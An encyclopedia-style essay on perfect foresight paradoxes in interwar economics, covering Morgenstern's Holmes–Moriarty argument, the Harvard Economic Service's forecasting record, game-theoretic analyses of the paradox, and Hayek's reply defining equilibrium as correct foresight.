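# Perfect foresight paradoxes in interwar economics and the prediction of rational agents

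## Economic equilibrium and foresight between the wars

Perfect foresight paradoxes are problems that arise when people try to predict one another. Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of a business slump can affect what it predicts, because people may read it and act on it. Similarly, traders must guess what other traders will do while those traders are guessing about them. The problem took shape in economics between the two world wars, when theorists had begun to ask how much of the future people must know for an economy to be in equilibrium, and American firms were selling forecasts by subscription. The Viennese economist Oskar Morgenstern (1902–1977) raised it in a 1928 book on business forecasting, and in 1935 he argued that it makes perfect foresight impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that under certain conditions a published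 forecast can come true even though people react to it. Game theorists, philosophers and researchers who study artificial agents have since worked on versions of the same problem.

### Equilibrium, best replies and fixed points

A single market is in equilibrium when buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell. Suppose a town's bakers bake 1,000 loaves a day when the price is 50 cents a loaf, but their customers want 1,200. Some customers go without, and the bakers discover they can charge more. At 60 cents, the bakers bake 1,100 loaves and customers want the same number, so nobody has a reason to do anything different the next day.

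Léon Walras, a French economist who taught at Lausanne, extended this picture in the 1870s to all markets at once. In his theory, one set of equations expresses how much of each good every person wants to buy or sell, given all the prices, and another sets demand equal to supply in each market. A list of prices that solves all the equations together is an equilibrium of the economy. Walras also described how a market might reach such prices, with the price changing wherever demand and supply differ until they match.

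The idea does not depend on prices. In its general form, an equilibrium is a state in which no one, given what the others do, has reason to change plans. A person's *best reply* is the choice that serves him best, given what he expects the others to do. Suppose Anna and Ben want to meet, and each can go to the café or to the station. If Anna expects Ben at the café, her best reply is the café. If both go there, each has made the best reply to the other, and they are in equilibrium. (Both going to the station would be another equilibrium, so the concept does not always single out one result.)

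A *fixed point* is a value that a function returns unchanged. The function that halves a number and adds 3 has the fixed point 6, because 6/2 + 3 = 6. The function that adds 1 to a number has no fixed point.

Suppose we replace Anna's and Ben's plans with each person's best reply to the other's plan. A pair of plans that stays the same is a fixed point of this procedure, and it is also an equilibrium. Now suppose that Anna still wants to meet Ben but Ben wants to avoid her. If both plan to go to the café, Ben's best reply is to go to the station. Anna's best reply is then the station too, which makes Ben's best reply the café, and the cycle continues. No pair of definite choices stays the same. Morgenstern's standard example, the flight of Sherlock Holmes from Professor Moriarty, has this structure.

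### Why equilibrium seemed to need foresight

The bread market above leaves out plans that extend over time. A baker buys an oven this year because of the prices he expects for bread and flour in later years, and the plans of the oven-maker, the miller and the customers also depend on expected prices. Glasner (2017) explains in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* that if people base their plans on different expected prices, not all the expectations can come true, and somebody will have to revise a plan. So an equilibrium over time is possible only if people expect the same future prices and those expectations are correct. Friedrich Hayek in Vienna, and Erik Lindahl and Gunnar Myrdal in Sweden, worked out this notion of equilibrium in the late 1920s.

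Walras had avoided the problem of foresight within a single round of trading, but not between rounds. *Hicks on Walrasian Equilibrium in the 1930s and Beyond* (Donzelli, 2010) recounts the objection that if people trade while prices are still moving, their trades change the conditions that determine the equilibrium. In the 1900 edition of his treatise, Walras answered by supposing that people first exchange only tickets, which are promises to buy, sell or produce. They revise these promises as prices change and carry them out only once equilibrium is reached. Nobody needs to foresee anything within the round, since anyone who dislikes a new price can withdraw the ticket. But the machines ordered in one round start work only afterwards, when conditions may have changed. Vilfredo Pareto, Walras's successor at Lausanne, also divided time into periods, each with its own equilibrium. Neither of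 them stated what the buyer of a machine has to know about later periods, and Morgenstern could find no explicit treatment of foresight in either.

Economists could also avoid the problem by assuming that nothing changes. In *Gleichgewicht und Konjunktur* ("Equilibrium and the Trade Cycle", 1933), the British economist John Hicks distinguished two readings of Pareto's loose definition of equilibrium. It might describe one moment at which people settle provisional bargains, or a market that goes on day after day with the same people and the same wants. Hicks preferred the continuing market, where foresight is easy because tomorrow resembles today. But as Donzelli points out, the equations then fit only an economy with no net saving, where the stock of machines and buildings never grows. Morgenstern disliked static theory for a deeper reason. He wrote that people no longer make choices at all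 in an economy where everything stands still. Economists who wanted to write about growth or crises had to let conditions change, and then had to assume either that people saw the changes coming or that they made mistakes.

The economists who stated the requirement explicitly asked for quite different things. The American economist Frank Knight wrote in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) that perfect competition presupposes "practical omniscience" on the part of everyone in the market. He did not believe that anyone had it, but he used the assumption to explain profit. He argued that competition among people who knew everything would eliminate profit, so real profits must be due to uncertainty. Hicks concluded that people who knew the date and size of every future payment would have no reason to keep cash, because they could lend out each idle sum until the day they needed it. This makes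 perfect foresight an awkward assumption for a theory of booms and slumps, which are hard to discuss without money.

Hayek was more exact about what people must foresee. In a 1933 lecture in Copenhagen he said that the usual concept of equilibrium implies that everyone correctly foresees both changes in outside conditions and the behaviour of the people they expect to deal with. Foresight of other people's behaviour matters most for the paradoxes. A person could conceivably know next year's harvest, because it does not depend on what he predicts, but what other people will do depends on what they expect, including what they expect of him. The term "omniscience" hides this difference. In *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), Hayek remarked that several recent attempts to go beyond traditional equilibrium analysis had all come down to the question of foresight. The same lecture contains his reply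 to Morgenstern.

### The forecasting business of the 1920s

Meanwhile, businessmen were paying for forecasts. *Futures Past* (Lenel, Köster and Fritsche, 2020) describes how the crisis of 1907 led to many forecasting services in the United States. Some relied on common sense and others on simple extrapolation. The most admired was the Harvard Economic Service, which grew out of a committee that Harvard appointed in 1917 to study business statistics. It began issuing forecasts in 1919, and a subscription cost $100 a year.

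The Harvard Economic Service's main product was a chart of three curves, A for speculation, B for business and C for money. Warren Persons, the statistician who designed it, explained the method in a pamphlet for subscribers, *Interpretation of the Index of General Business Conditions* (1922). He began with monthly figures such as pig iron output or the interest rate on short-term loans to companies. He removed the long-run trend from each series, by fitting a straight line and expressing each month as a percentage of it, and then removed the usual seasonal swing. This left the rise and fall of the business cycle. He sorted twelve such series into three groups by when they peaked and troughed, and averaged each group. Stock prices and the volume of New York bank clearings moved earliest and made up curve A. Commodity prices, pig iron and bank clearings elsewhere formed curve B, and interest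 rates and bank loans and deposits, which moved last, formed curve C. From 1903 to 1914, the major movements of A came before those of B, and those of B before those of C. The service told its clients that a fall in A meant business would fall within six to twelve months.

Persons relied on the order in which the curves moved. He did not assume that cycles have a fixed length, since he had found intervals between depressions of anything from 26 to 44 months. For example, interest rates had stood at 8 per cent in October 1920 and began to drop fast in April 1921. Business had improved ten to twelve months after similar drops in 1904, 1908 and 1910–11, so he predicted a substantial improvement between February and April 1922.

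The pattern was impressive but rested on little evidence. Each phase of the cycle had occurred only three times in the years from which Persons derived his rules, and he left out the war years, when the relations between the curves broke down. Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986), in *Forecasting the Depression*, add that the Harvard group had searched many statistical series for ones that would work as a forecasting index, using data from those same years, and that this search partly produced the close fit. Early real-time forecasts were less accurate. In February 1921 The Harvard Crimson printed one that predicted a moderate revival of business that spring, but by Persons's later figures manufacturing kept shrinking until July.

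The service failed badly at the end of the decade. It warned of a recession in the spring of 1929, but on 2 November, days after the stock market crash, it told clients that the downturn would not lead to a depression. In December it forecast recovery for the following spring, and in June 1931 it still believed that improvement was under way. It closed in the aftermath of the Depression.

Fair and colleagues also repeat a story about 1929 that the economist James Tobin heard from W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor involved with the service. That summer a statistical assistant saw signs of a sharp downturn in the charts. Crum saw no cause for alarm in business conditions and feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential source would itself damage the markets, so he kept it out of the published report. The data support the story only mildly, because curve A fell by more than ten per cent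 between March and June 1929 but other stock indices for those months show no such fall. Even if the story is not entirely accurate, the worry was reasonable for a forecaster with a large readership.

The Harvard method had imitators in Europe, Australia and South America, and the service's director, C. J. Bullock, made agreements with foreign economists, including John Maynard Keynes. Friedman (2009), in *The Harvard Economic Service and the Problems of Forecasting*, reports that critics objected to its purely empirical approach. Even the forecasters trusted their curves less than the public did. Lenel and colleagues report that by the early 1920s they were increasingly basing forecasts on what manufacturers and bankers told them of their plans. Some of these manufacturers and bankers would both influence the outcomes being forecast and read the forecasts.

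### Morgenstern's case against economic forecasting

Morgenstern used his time at Harvard in the 1920s to write an appraisal of economic forecasting, which he published in Vienna as *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) ("Economic Forecasting"). He set forecasters a severe standard, writing that "every forecast must become true, otherwise it is entirely worthless". His thesis was that economic theory and statistics cannot, in principle, yield forecasts of the economy. Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, separates the grounds he gave, which support the thesis to very different degrees.

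Morgenstern objected that economic data are too few and too dissimilar for statistical induction. Probabilistic methods need many comparable cases, but economists have only a handful of business cycles, each with its own history. Persons's three cycles illustrate this.

Morgenstern also objected that the economy is too complex to forecast. He argued that prices are only the surface of underlying processes, which a forecaster has to understand, but that these processes are too irregular to predict and economists can discover only loose and inexact laws about them. He therefore dismissed the Harvard curves.

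Morgenstern's remaining objection to economic forecasting was that the public reacts to forecasts. Unlike an astronomer's prediction, which has no effect on the stars, an economist's prediction can change what people expect and therefore what they do. Morgenstern wrote, in a passage that Friedman quotes in *Fortune Tellers* (2014), that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". For example, if a service forecasts high prices for the autumn, sellers may hold their goods back until then, and the extra supply keeps prices down.

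Poor data and complexity are serious obstacles, and the record of 1929 supports Morgenstern on this point. Fair and colleagues applied modern statistical methods to the figures of the Harvard service and of its rival at Yale, Irving Fisher. Both had been systematically too optimistic, yet nothing in the figures showed that the optimism was unwarranted. But these obstacles do not make forecasting impossible in principle. Longer series and better theories could reduce them, and a forecaster with a lower standard than Morgenstern's could tolerate some error. The argument from reaction, by contrast, would apply even to a forecaster with complete data and a correct theory, provided that he published.

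That proviso limits the argument, since a forecast that nobody hears cannot provoke a reaction. The argument also has a gap, because people's reactions need not make the forecast false. Crum feared that a forecast of a slump could help to bring the slump about, and Lenel and colleagues cite Morgenstern's own book for the point that forecasts can create the conditions that make them come true. The fact that people react also does not imply that every possible forecast would fail, which is the question the 1954 papers took up. Leonard remarks that Morgenstern approached prediction in several ways and sometimes contradicted himself.

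The American economist Arthur Marget nevertheless praised the book in his 1929 review, *Morgenstern on the Methodology of Economic Forecasting*, in the *Journal of Political Economy*. He called it one of those rare books that can turn a field in a new direction, and said it would deserve the closest attention even if its specific arguments proved unsound. He admired Morgenstern for stepping back from the details of the various methods to examine the assumptions they shared, and credited him with courage for challenging the institutes that were then spending heavily on forecasting.

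Morgenstern himself later directed an institute of this kind, the Austrian Institute for Business Cycle Research, from 1931 until the Nazis dismissed him in 1938. During those years he returned to the argument from reaction and applied it to equilibrium theory, where the people in the market, rather than a forecasting service, make the predictions.

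## Morgenstern's argument against perfect foresight

Morgenstern made the new argument in a 1935 paper, "Vollkommene Voraussicht und wirtschaftliches Gleichgewicht", published in English in 1976 as *Perfect foresight and economic equilibrium*. Frank Knight, who had himself assumed "practical omniscience", translated it. Morgenstern asked whose foresight economists meant when they made it a condition of equilibrium, what these people were supposed to foresee, and over what period.

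### What a person with perfect foresight has to know

Everyone in the market must have perfect foresight, because one trader's mistake upsets the plans of those who deal with him. Suppose a baker wants to know next year's price of flour. That price depends on how much flour other bakers will buy, which depends on their wages and on the price of cake, and so on with no natural stopping place. In a passage translated in Moll (2025), *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Morgenstern concluded that because all economic processes depend on one another, nobody could foresee even a small part of them without foreseeing the rest. The facts that matter most are the actions of individual people, since prices result from these. So the baker must know how his own actions affect prices, how everybody else's do, and how his own future behaviour will change the behaviour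 of others.

Morgenstern took "full" and "perfect" foresight to mean foresight over an unlimited period. The baker's case suggests why it is hard to set a shorter limit. An oven that lasts ten years is a good purchase only if bread still sells well in the tenth year, and the price in that year will depend on how many ovens other bakers are buying then, based on what they foresee for the following ten years. Theorists were free to assume more limited foresight, but Morgenstern demanded that they state the limit exactly. He also thought that with a limit, the assumption would no longer make everyone's behaviour fully rational, which was why theorists wanted it.

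He concluded that equilibrium theory described "demigods who are exactly alike among themselves" rather than ordinary human beings, and he called the assumption nonsensical. A theorist can accept this objection to the theory's realism and keep the theory, as Knight did.

Economists still raise Morgenstern's objection, though macroeconomic models now commonly assume rational expectations instead of perfect foresight. Under rational expectations, people's forecasts agree with those of the economist's own model, apart from shocks that nobody could predict. Moll applies the objection to models in which households differ in income and wealth. In these models, interest rates depend on how wealth is distributed across the population, so a person considering a mortgage would have to forecast that entire distribution. Economists struggle to solve the resulting equations even with their best numerical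 methods, and Moll finds it implausible that households solve them. He wants models in which people forecast interest rates directly, for instance by learning from past rates.

Perfect foresight could be wildly unrealistic and still be consistent. For the claim that it contradicts itself, Morgenstern turned to a detective story.

### The flight from Victoria Station

In Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Final Problem" (1893), Sherlock Holmes leaves London with the criminal mastermind Professor Moriarty in pursuit. In the retelling in Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*, Moriarty sees Holmes on the Dover train at Victoria Station, too late to board it, and hires a single railway carriage to follow. The Dover train stops at Canterbury on the way, so Moriarty has to decide whether to stop there too or go straight on to Dover.

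Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's carriage rush past. In *Memoirs of Sherlock Holmes* he remarks that there are limits to Moriarty's intelligence, and that it would have been a masterstroke "had he deduced what I would deduce and acted accordingly".

Morgenstern reasoned that if Moriarty had made that deduction, he would have stopped at Canterbury. But a Holmes who foresaw this would have stayed on the train to Dover. Moriarty, foreseeing that, would also have gone to Dover, which would make Canterbury safe for Holmes again. Morgenstern imagined that the two might think for so long that they never acted, or that the weaker mind might surrender to the other at Victoria, making the journey unnecessary. He first used the story in his 1928 book to argue against economic forecasting, and in 1935 he used it against equilibrium theory.

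According to Morgenstern, this chain of guesses "can never be broken by an act of knowledge", only by an arbitrary decision, which he called a resolution. Holmes might simply decide to get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty, who by assumption foresees everything, would have to foresee this resolution too and would act on it, and Holmes would have to foresee that. Morgenstern therefore called the paradox insoluble.

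Morgenstern thought the problem was general. He wrote that similar examples could come from anywhere, and that the situation gets much worse with more than two people, as in a market. He concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are irreconcilable.

### The argument in four premises

The endless chain makes the problem vivid, but it hides the assumptions that produce it. There are four:

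1. Each man makes a definite choice, Canterbury or Dover.
2. Each man correctly foresees the other's choice.
3. Each man gives a best reply to the choice he foresees.
4. Holmes wants to get off at a different station from Moriarty, and Moriarty wants to get off at the same station as Holmes.

The two men can make only four pairs of choices.

| Holmes gets off at | Moriarty gets off at | Who should have chosen differently |
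|---|---|---|
| Canterbury | Canterbury | Holmes, who would have escaped at Dover |
| Canterbury | Dover | Moriarty, who would have caught Holmes at Canterbury |
| Dover | Dover | Holmes, who would have escaped at Canterbury |
| Dover | Canterbury | Moriarty, who would have caught Holmes at Dover |

In every row, one man either failed to foresee the other's choice or foresaw it but did not give his best reply, so the four premises cannot all be true.

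This proof does not need the chain of guesses. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger 1995) states the general principle behind it. If all players are rational, and each knows what he wants and what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This is because each player's choice is the best one given what the others actually do, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. So if no pair of definite choices is in equilibrium, two rational players cannot both know what the other will choose.

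Aumann and Brandenburger point out that the players do not also have to know that the others know. So the contradiction would arise even if Holmes and Moriarty each foresaw the other's station without considering what the other was thinking.

At least one premise must be false, and it matters which. The first possibility is that the men can be wrong about each other, as in Doyle's story, where Holmes foresees Moriarty's choice but Moriarty does not foresee Holmes's. It would be equally consistent for Moriarty alone to have foresight, in which case Holmes would die at the station. Either man can predict the other perfectly, as long as they do not both have this ability.

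If instead the men foresee each other correctly but do not always give their best reply, any row of the table can occur. Morgenstern's surrender at Victoria is an example, because the man who surrenders sees that he is beaten and stops trying. Equilibrium theorists could hardly accept this solution, since they explain behavior by assuming that people choose the best option they see.

A subtler change to the same premise is to drop the table's assumption that Moriarty's choice stays fixed when Holmes considers another station. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) describes a branch of game theory that does this, based on an idea of the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. If a player had chosen differently, the others would have anticipated the different choice. If Moriarty catches Holmes at Canterbury, Holmes has nothing to regret, because Moriarty would also have been waiting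 at Dover. But if Holmes escapes, Moriarty has nothing to regret either, because Holmes would have anticipated a different choice and escaped anyway. All four rows become acceptable, and the two men cannot work out which will occur. The theory also has its own notion of equilibrium for games in which players choose without seeing each other's moves, and some games have no equilibrium of this kind.

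Holmes and Moriarty could also choose at random. If Holmes tosses a coin, Moriarty can foresee the odds but not the station. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later adopted this solution.

The remaining premise is about what the two men want. If the paradox is as general as Morgenstern thought, it should still arise when they want something else.

### Two friends on the same line

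In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) kept the train journeys from the Holmes and Moriarty story but changed the prizes. In one version, both men win if they get off at the same station, whichever it is, like two friends trying to find each other after being separated at Victoria.

As with Anna and Ben, there are two equilibria, one at each station. In both, each man correctly foresees the other's choice and gives his best reply to it, a test that every row of the table failed. In another of Schelling's versions, both men still win only by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at the other. Both ways of meeting still pass the test, so a partial conflict of interest does not bring the paradox back.

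Yet the friends face the same endless chain, in which each must guess what the other guesses that he will guess. Schelling notes that this spiral is present in all his versions of the story. The friends' difficulty is different, because two outcomes are consistent and deduction cannot tell them which to expect. Schelling's answer is that people look for something conspicuous that the other will also notice. For example, in 1959 Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed that astronomers listen for signals from other civilisations at 1,420 megacycles, where hydrogen gives off its characteristic radio emission, because every observer in the universe must know of that frequency. Such a clue helps people who want to find each other, but it doesn't help a fugitive, because his pursuer notices it too.

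The friends can be right about each other without settling the whole chain of what each thinks the other thinks. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a game in which two players, Rowena and Colin, each pick one of two options. Each gets 2 if both pick the better option, 1 if both pick the worse, and nothing if they pick differently. Both pick the worse option, and each is certain that the other will. But Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is unsure what she will do. This doesn't affect her choice, because she only needs to know what he will choose. The example also shows that correct foresight does not guarantee a good result.

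A market is in some ways closer to the friends' case than to the chase, since buyers and sellers both gain from trade. It can still look like a chase. Moll sets out the example that John Muth used when he introduced rational expectations in 1961. Suppliers must decide how much to produce before they know the price. We measure prices and quantities as differences from their normal levels, and leave out random shocks. If p is the price, buyers want −βp. If suppliers expect the price p<sup>e</sup>, they produce γp<sup>e</sup>. (β and γ are positive numbers.) The price that makes these two quantities equal is

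p = −(γ/β) p<sup>e</sup>.

If suppliers expect a high price, they produce a lot and the price turns out low. If they expect a low price, it turns out high. Both expectations are self-defeating, as is each of Moriarty's plans if Holmes foresees it. But if suppliers expect the normal price, so that p<sup>e</sup> = 0, the equation gives p = 0, and they are right. This is possible because the price can settle between too high and too low, while Holmes has only two stations to choose from.

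Morgenstern's claim that the paradox is general therefore goes too far. It arises where no equilibrium exists, and in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* Glasner also traces the impossibility of foresight in the chase to the missing equilibrium. Morgenstern wanted to show that foresight and equilibrium are incompatible, but the suppliers in Muth's market have both.

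Morgenstern can be partly defended, because unlimited foresight has to cover everything that happens in an economy, and some of what happens really is a chase. Smugglers want to land where the customs officers are not, and the officers want to be where the smugglers land. One such contest is enough to show that people who all act on their foresight cannot all foresee everything. Morgenstern could have drawn a stronger conclusion from his view that nobody can foresee any part of the economy without foreseeing the whole, since one unpredictable smuggler would then make everything else unpredictable too. But that view is surely too strong. Where a smuggler lands tonight has almost no effect on the price of bread, so a baker can predict the price without knowing where the smuggler will land.

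### People who know the theory about themselves

Morgenstern had another argument, which does not depend on conflict. To foresee the distant effects of what they and others do, people would have to understand how the whole economy works, which means mastering economic theory. Economists who assume perfect foresight are therefore assuming that the people they study already have the theory that economists are still trying to find. Morgenstern contrasted this with physics, where nobody supposes that atoms know the laws of physics or make assumptions about what other atoms will do.

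Morgenstern thought that Bertrand Russell's theory of types might offer a remedy. In 1901 Russell had found a contradiction in the idea of a set that contains exactly those sets that do not contain themselves. Such a set would contain itself if and only if it did not. To prevent such contradictions, Russell sorted sets into levels and allowed a set to contain only things from a lower level. Economists could similarly place people's beliefs about prices on one level and the theory that describes those beliefs on the level above, so that no trader's beliefs could include the theory.

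This would remove the circle, but it would save the theory by giving up perfect foresight, because traders who cannot hold the theory cannot use it to foresee anything. It is also doubtful that the circle needs removing. Russell's set is contradictory by its own definition, but a person can know a true theory about people without contradiction. Drivers in Britain know that other drivers keep to the left, and this is true partly because they all know it. Similarly, if Muth's suppliers know the equation for the price, they expect the normal price, and the equation then gives the normal price. The circle causes trouble when knowing the theory gives people a reason to act differently from what it predicts, as it would if Holmes and Moriarty both read a theory of where they will get off the train.

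### The observer outside the economy

Morgenstern also considered an all-seeing observer who takes no part in the economy. He set this figure aside because economists had attributed perfect foresight to buyers and sellers. But the observer helps to show what the paradox rules out.

Suppose a stationmaster at Victoria knows that Holmes will get off at Canterbury and that Moriarty will go on to Dover. If he keeps this to himself, there is no contradiction, since the four premises concern only the two men's foresight. He can even tell Holmes where Moriarty is going, because Holmes will still get off at Canterbury and both forecasts will come true. But if he tells Moriarty where Holmes is going, he becomes a participant, because Moriarty will then stop at Canterbury and the forecast about Moriarty will be false.

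Holmes and Moriarty may be as predictable as the planets to someone who only watches them. The paradox limits what people can know about each other when each will act on that knowledge. But in a market, nearly everyone with an interest in the price is also a buyer or a seller, so economists cannot avoid the paradox by assuming that only an outside observer has perfect foresight.

### Firms that foresee each other's prices

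Economists had made perfect foresight a condition of perfect competition. Morgenstern replied that such foresight would end competition, because firms that had it would settle on the monopoly price, the most profitable price for a single seller.

Suppose two neighbours each own a spring and sell identical bottles of water, which cost them nothing to fill. At 5 cents a bottle, customers buy 500 bottles a day, and every cent off the price sells another 100. The neighbours together earn most at 5 cents, taking in $25 a day, or $12.50 each. One neighbour could charge 4 cents, win all the customers and take in $24. But if she foresees that the other will match any cut at once, she knows they would split the $24 and earn $12 each. So neither cuts the price, and it stays at the monopoly level.

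Each neighbour in this example foresees how the other *would* respond to a price cut that never happens, while Holmes and Moriarty in the chase foresee only what the other *will* do. If the neighbours had only this simpler kind of foresight, the result would be nearly the opposite. A neighbour who knows that the other will charge 5 cents does best to charge 4. One who knows that the other will charge 4 does best to charge 3, and so on until both charge 1 cent, where a further cut would bring in nothing. The price therefore depends on whether "full foresight" includes foresight of reactions. In either case the neighbours can predict each other correctly, so the paradox does not arise here either.

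### What Morgenstern concluded for economics

Morgenstern concluded that economists should remove the assumption of perfect foresight from equilibrium theory. He then asked whether equilibrium is possible when people's foresight is faulty and varies from person to person. He did not answer the question, but he suggested that foresight might never have been part of the theory, since nobody had proved a connection between the existence of an equilibrium and any assumption about what people foresee.

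This suspicion had some basis, since Walras's tickets had made foresight unnecessary within a single round of trading. But economists who wanted to explain multi-year plans needed some assumption about expectations, and Morgenstern had shown that unlimited foresight for everyone was a bad one. Hayek, whose theory of equilibrium over time relied on foresight, replied two years later with a much weaker requirement.

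## Hayek's reply: correct foresight

Hayek presented *Economics and Knowledge* to the London Economic Club in November 1936 and published it the following February. His subject was wider than Morgenstern's. He thought the formal theory of equilibrium consisted of tautologies, statements that only spell out their own assumptions. Economists could learn about the real world from it only by adding claims about how people acquire knowledge. To show this, he had to define equilibrium precisely, and his definition requires much less than the perfect foresight Morgenstern had attacked.

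### Equilibrium as compatible plans

Hayek started with a single person, whose actions are in equilibrium with one another when they all belong to one plan. Suppose a woman saves all year to open a shop in December. If she learns in October that she cannot rent the premises and gives up, her earlier saving no longer fits her later actions. Her equilibrium lasts only as long as the expectations behind her plan prove correct.

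In a society, people's plans also have to fit together. This requires everyone to expect the same outside events, since a farmer who counts on drought and one who counts on rain cannot both be right about the same summer. Each person must also expect exactly the actions that others intend to take.

Hayek's example was house-building. Suppose brickmakers and plumbers are preparing materials for 100 houses, and buyers are saving enough to pay for 100. They may all be able to carry out their plans, so they are in equilibrium. A flood might still destroy the bricks, and Hayek would say that an outside event had then disturbed the equilibrium. But if the buyers were saving for only 80 houses, they would not be in equilibrium with the builders, because somebody would have to change plans even without a flood.

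To be in equilibrium at any one moment, people must be right about one another's intentions and agree about outside events. People who all expect a dry spring can therefore be in equilibrium even if the spring turns out wet, because their plans were compatible when they made them. Hayek wanted this result, since otherwise economists could tell only at the end of a period whether a society had been in equilibrium at the start. An equilibrium continues for as long as events match people's expectations, even if conditions change. Hayek remarked that if the seasons suddenly stopped, the constant weather would count as the disturbance.

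### What people have to be right about

Economists had treated foresight as a condition that must hold before an economy can reach equilibrium. Hayek replied that correct foresight is "the defining characteristic of a state of equilibrium". It does not cause an equilibrium, just as having three sides does not cause a figure to become a triangle. Morgenstern had suspected that foresight might have nothing to do with equilibrium, since nobody had proved a connection, but under Hayek's definition the connection needs no proof.

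Glasner (2020), in *Hayek, Hicks, Radner and four equilibrium concepts*, accuses Morgenstern of mistaking a condition that must hold in equilibrium for one that brings equilibrium about. This is a little unfair to Morgenstern, who was criticising an assumption that other economists had made.

Hayek added that foresight need not extend indefinitely, and that people need to be right only about what matters to their own decisions. Morgenstern's baker had to foresee everything from wages to the price of cake, but Hayek's has to be right about the price of flour. If he expects to pay $20 a sack and does, his plan succeeds even if he has never thought about cake. If he buys an oven that will last ten years, he also has to be right about the price of bread over those years. Someone who buys an oven in the tenth year has to be right about the ten years after that, but neither has to foresee all twenty.

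Hayek held that the points that matter are those on which a person is bound to discover, while carrying out his plan, whether he was right. A baker, for example, will certainly learn what his own miller charges, but he may never learn that a mill two valleys away sells the same flour for less, even though he would change his plan if he did. Hayek concluded that an equilibrium may exist only because some people have no chance of learning facts that would change their plans, so it need not be the best arrangement available. Morgenstern had warned that theorists who limited foresight would have to give up the full rationality they wanted, which Hayek was willing to do.

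So equilibrium does not require omniscience. Morgenstern demanded it because he thought nobody could foresee any part of the economy without foreseeing the rest. Hayek's definition avoids this argument because it does not specify how people arrive at their expectations. Glasner points out that it would still hold if they did so by luck or supernatural powers. But if Morgenstern was right that only a demigod could work out the price of flour, ordinary bakers would be right only by luck, and equilibrium would be a rare accident. Hayek's reply shows that the theory is consistent, but its usefulness depends on whether people have some ordinary way of forming correct expectations.

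### How people come to be right

Hayek said that before economists can explain people's mistakes, "we must first explain why they should ever be right". He thought the only good reason to study equilibrium was the belief that economies tend towards it. That belief must mean that people's expectations become more correct over time, which is a factual claim that could be false. He admitted that economists were "pretty much in the dark" about when this happens and by what process.

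The usual answer was to assume a perfect market, in which everyone immediately learns of everything that happens. Hayek objected that people who know everything relevant are in equilibrium by definition, so the assumption only restates the conclusion. On this point he agreed with Morgenstern. He complained that economists had let an almost omniscient figure return "through the back door".

Economists also commonly assumed that conditions stay constant. Hayek replied that even if tastes and techniques never changed, each person's situation would still change, because other people act differently as they learn. If bakers learn that bread was scarce last year and bake more, millers and customers adjust, and the bakers then have something new to learn. He saw no reason for these adjustments to end. They resemble Morgenstern's endless chain of guesses, but they happen over years rather than in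 two men's heads.

Hayek set this problem aside and asked how knowledge scattered among many people could substitute for omniscience. Suppose one timber owner makes chairs and knows that timber is also used for fences. Another makes fences and knows about chairs, a third builds boats and knows about fences, and so on. None of them knows every use of timber. But if fences become more profitable, the boatbuilder will sell some of his timber to fence-makers, and the price will rise even for people who know nothing about fences. Hayek thought such a chain might be enough to connect all the uses of a resource, though he did not think it was the only condition for an efficient result.

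Hayek had just called learning the empirical part of economics, but he doubted that research on it would teach economists anything new. He mainly wanted them to be clear about which facts their conclusions depended on. Without those facts, his definition of equilibrium as correct foresight can look empty. When Glasner defended it in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium*, a reader named Mark Buchanan objected that it has virtually no relevance to real economies. Glasner answered that plane geometry may or may not be relevant to a spherical world, depending on the problem, and that a model of equilibrium gives economists a starting point. Hayek was stricter, since he saw no point in studying equilibrium unless economies tend towards it.

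### Whether Hayek was answering Morgenstern

Glasner calls Hayek's paper "apparently a response" to Morgenstern. He bases this on Carlo Zappia's 1999 suggestion that Morgenstern's attack prompted the paper, and on the close fit between Hayek's remarks about foresight and Morgenstern's complaints. The paper itself contains more direct evidence. Hayek writes that economists had "somewhat hotly debated" the relation between equilibrium and foresight, and in a note to those words he refers readers "particularly" to Morgenstern's 1935 article.

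Glasner also once asked Hayek about the paper. Hayek brought up his 1928 article on equilibrium over time and said he had been dissatisfied with something in it. Glasner no longer remembered what, but he guesses that Hayek regretted not having separated correct from perfect foresight. Even if he is right, we cannot tell from this who made Hayek see the difference.

Other historians trace the paper to different sources. According to *Hayek's Epistemic Theory of Industrial Fluctuations*, its argument came directly from Hayek's 1933 reply to Myrdal, who had criticised his theory of the business cycle. *Hayek's Challenge* recounts the economist Terence Hutchison's view that the paper marks Hayek's move from the method of Ludwig von Mises, who derived economics from self-evident principles, to that of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims must be open to refutation. Hayek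 does cite Popper in his first note. Caldwell (2016), in *F. A. Hayek and the economic calculus*, uses unpublished lecture notes to interpret the paper as an attempt to separate the pure logic of choice from the empirical part of economics.

These accounts are compatible with Glasner's, since a paper can have several origins. But Hayek mentions Morgenstern only in a note to one short passage, so it is safer to say that he answered Morgenstern in passing than that he wrote the paper to do so.

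### Holmes and Moriarty on Hayek's definition

Hayek did not discuss the chase, but his definition applies to it. Holmes and Moriarty are like builders preparing 100 houses for 80 buyers, in that somebody is bound to be disappointed. The builders and buyers could have agreed on 90 houses, but no pair of definite plans would suit both Holmes and Moriarty, so the chase has no equilibrium in definite plans.

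This answers Morgenstern's general claim that foresight and equilibrium are irreconcilable. On Hayek's definition an economist cannot have an equilibrium without correct foresight.

But with this answer Hayek concedes Morgenstern's point about conflicts, and his definition doesn't let us predict what Holmes and Moriarty will do. He also didn't offer a way to tell in advance whether a situation has a set of compatible plans. If much of economic life resembled the chase, an economist with only this definition could predict little more than that somebody's expectations would be wrong.

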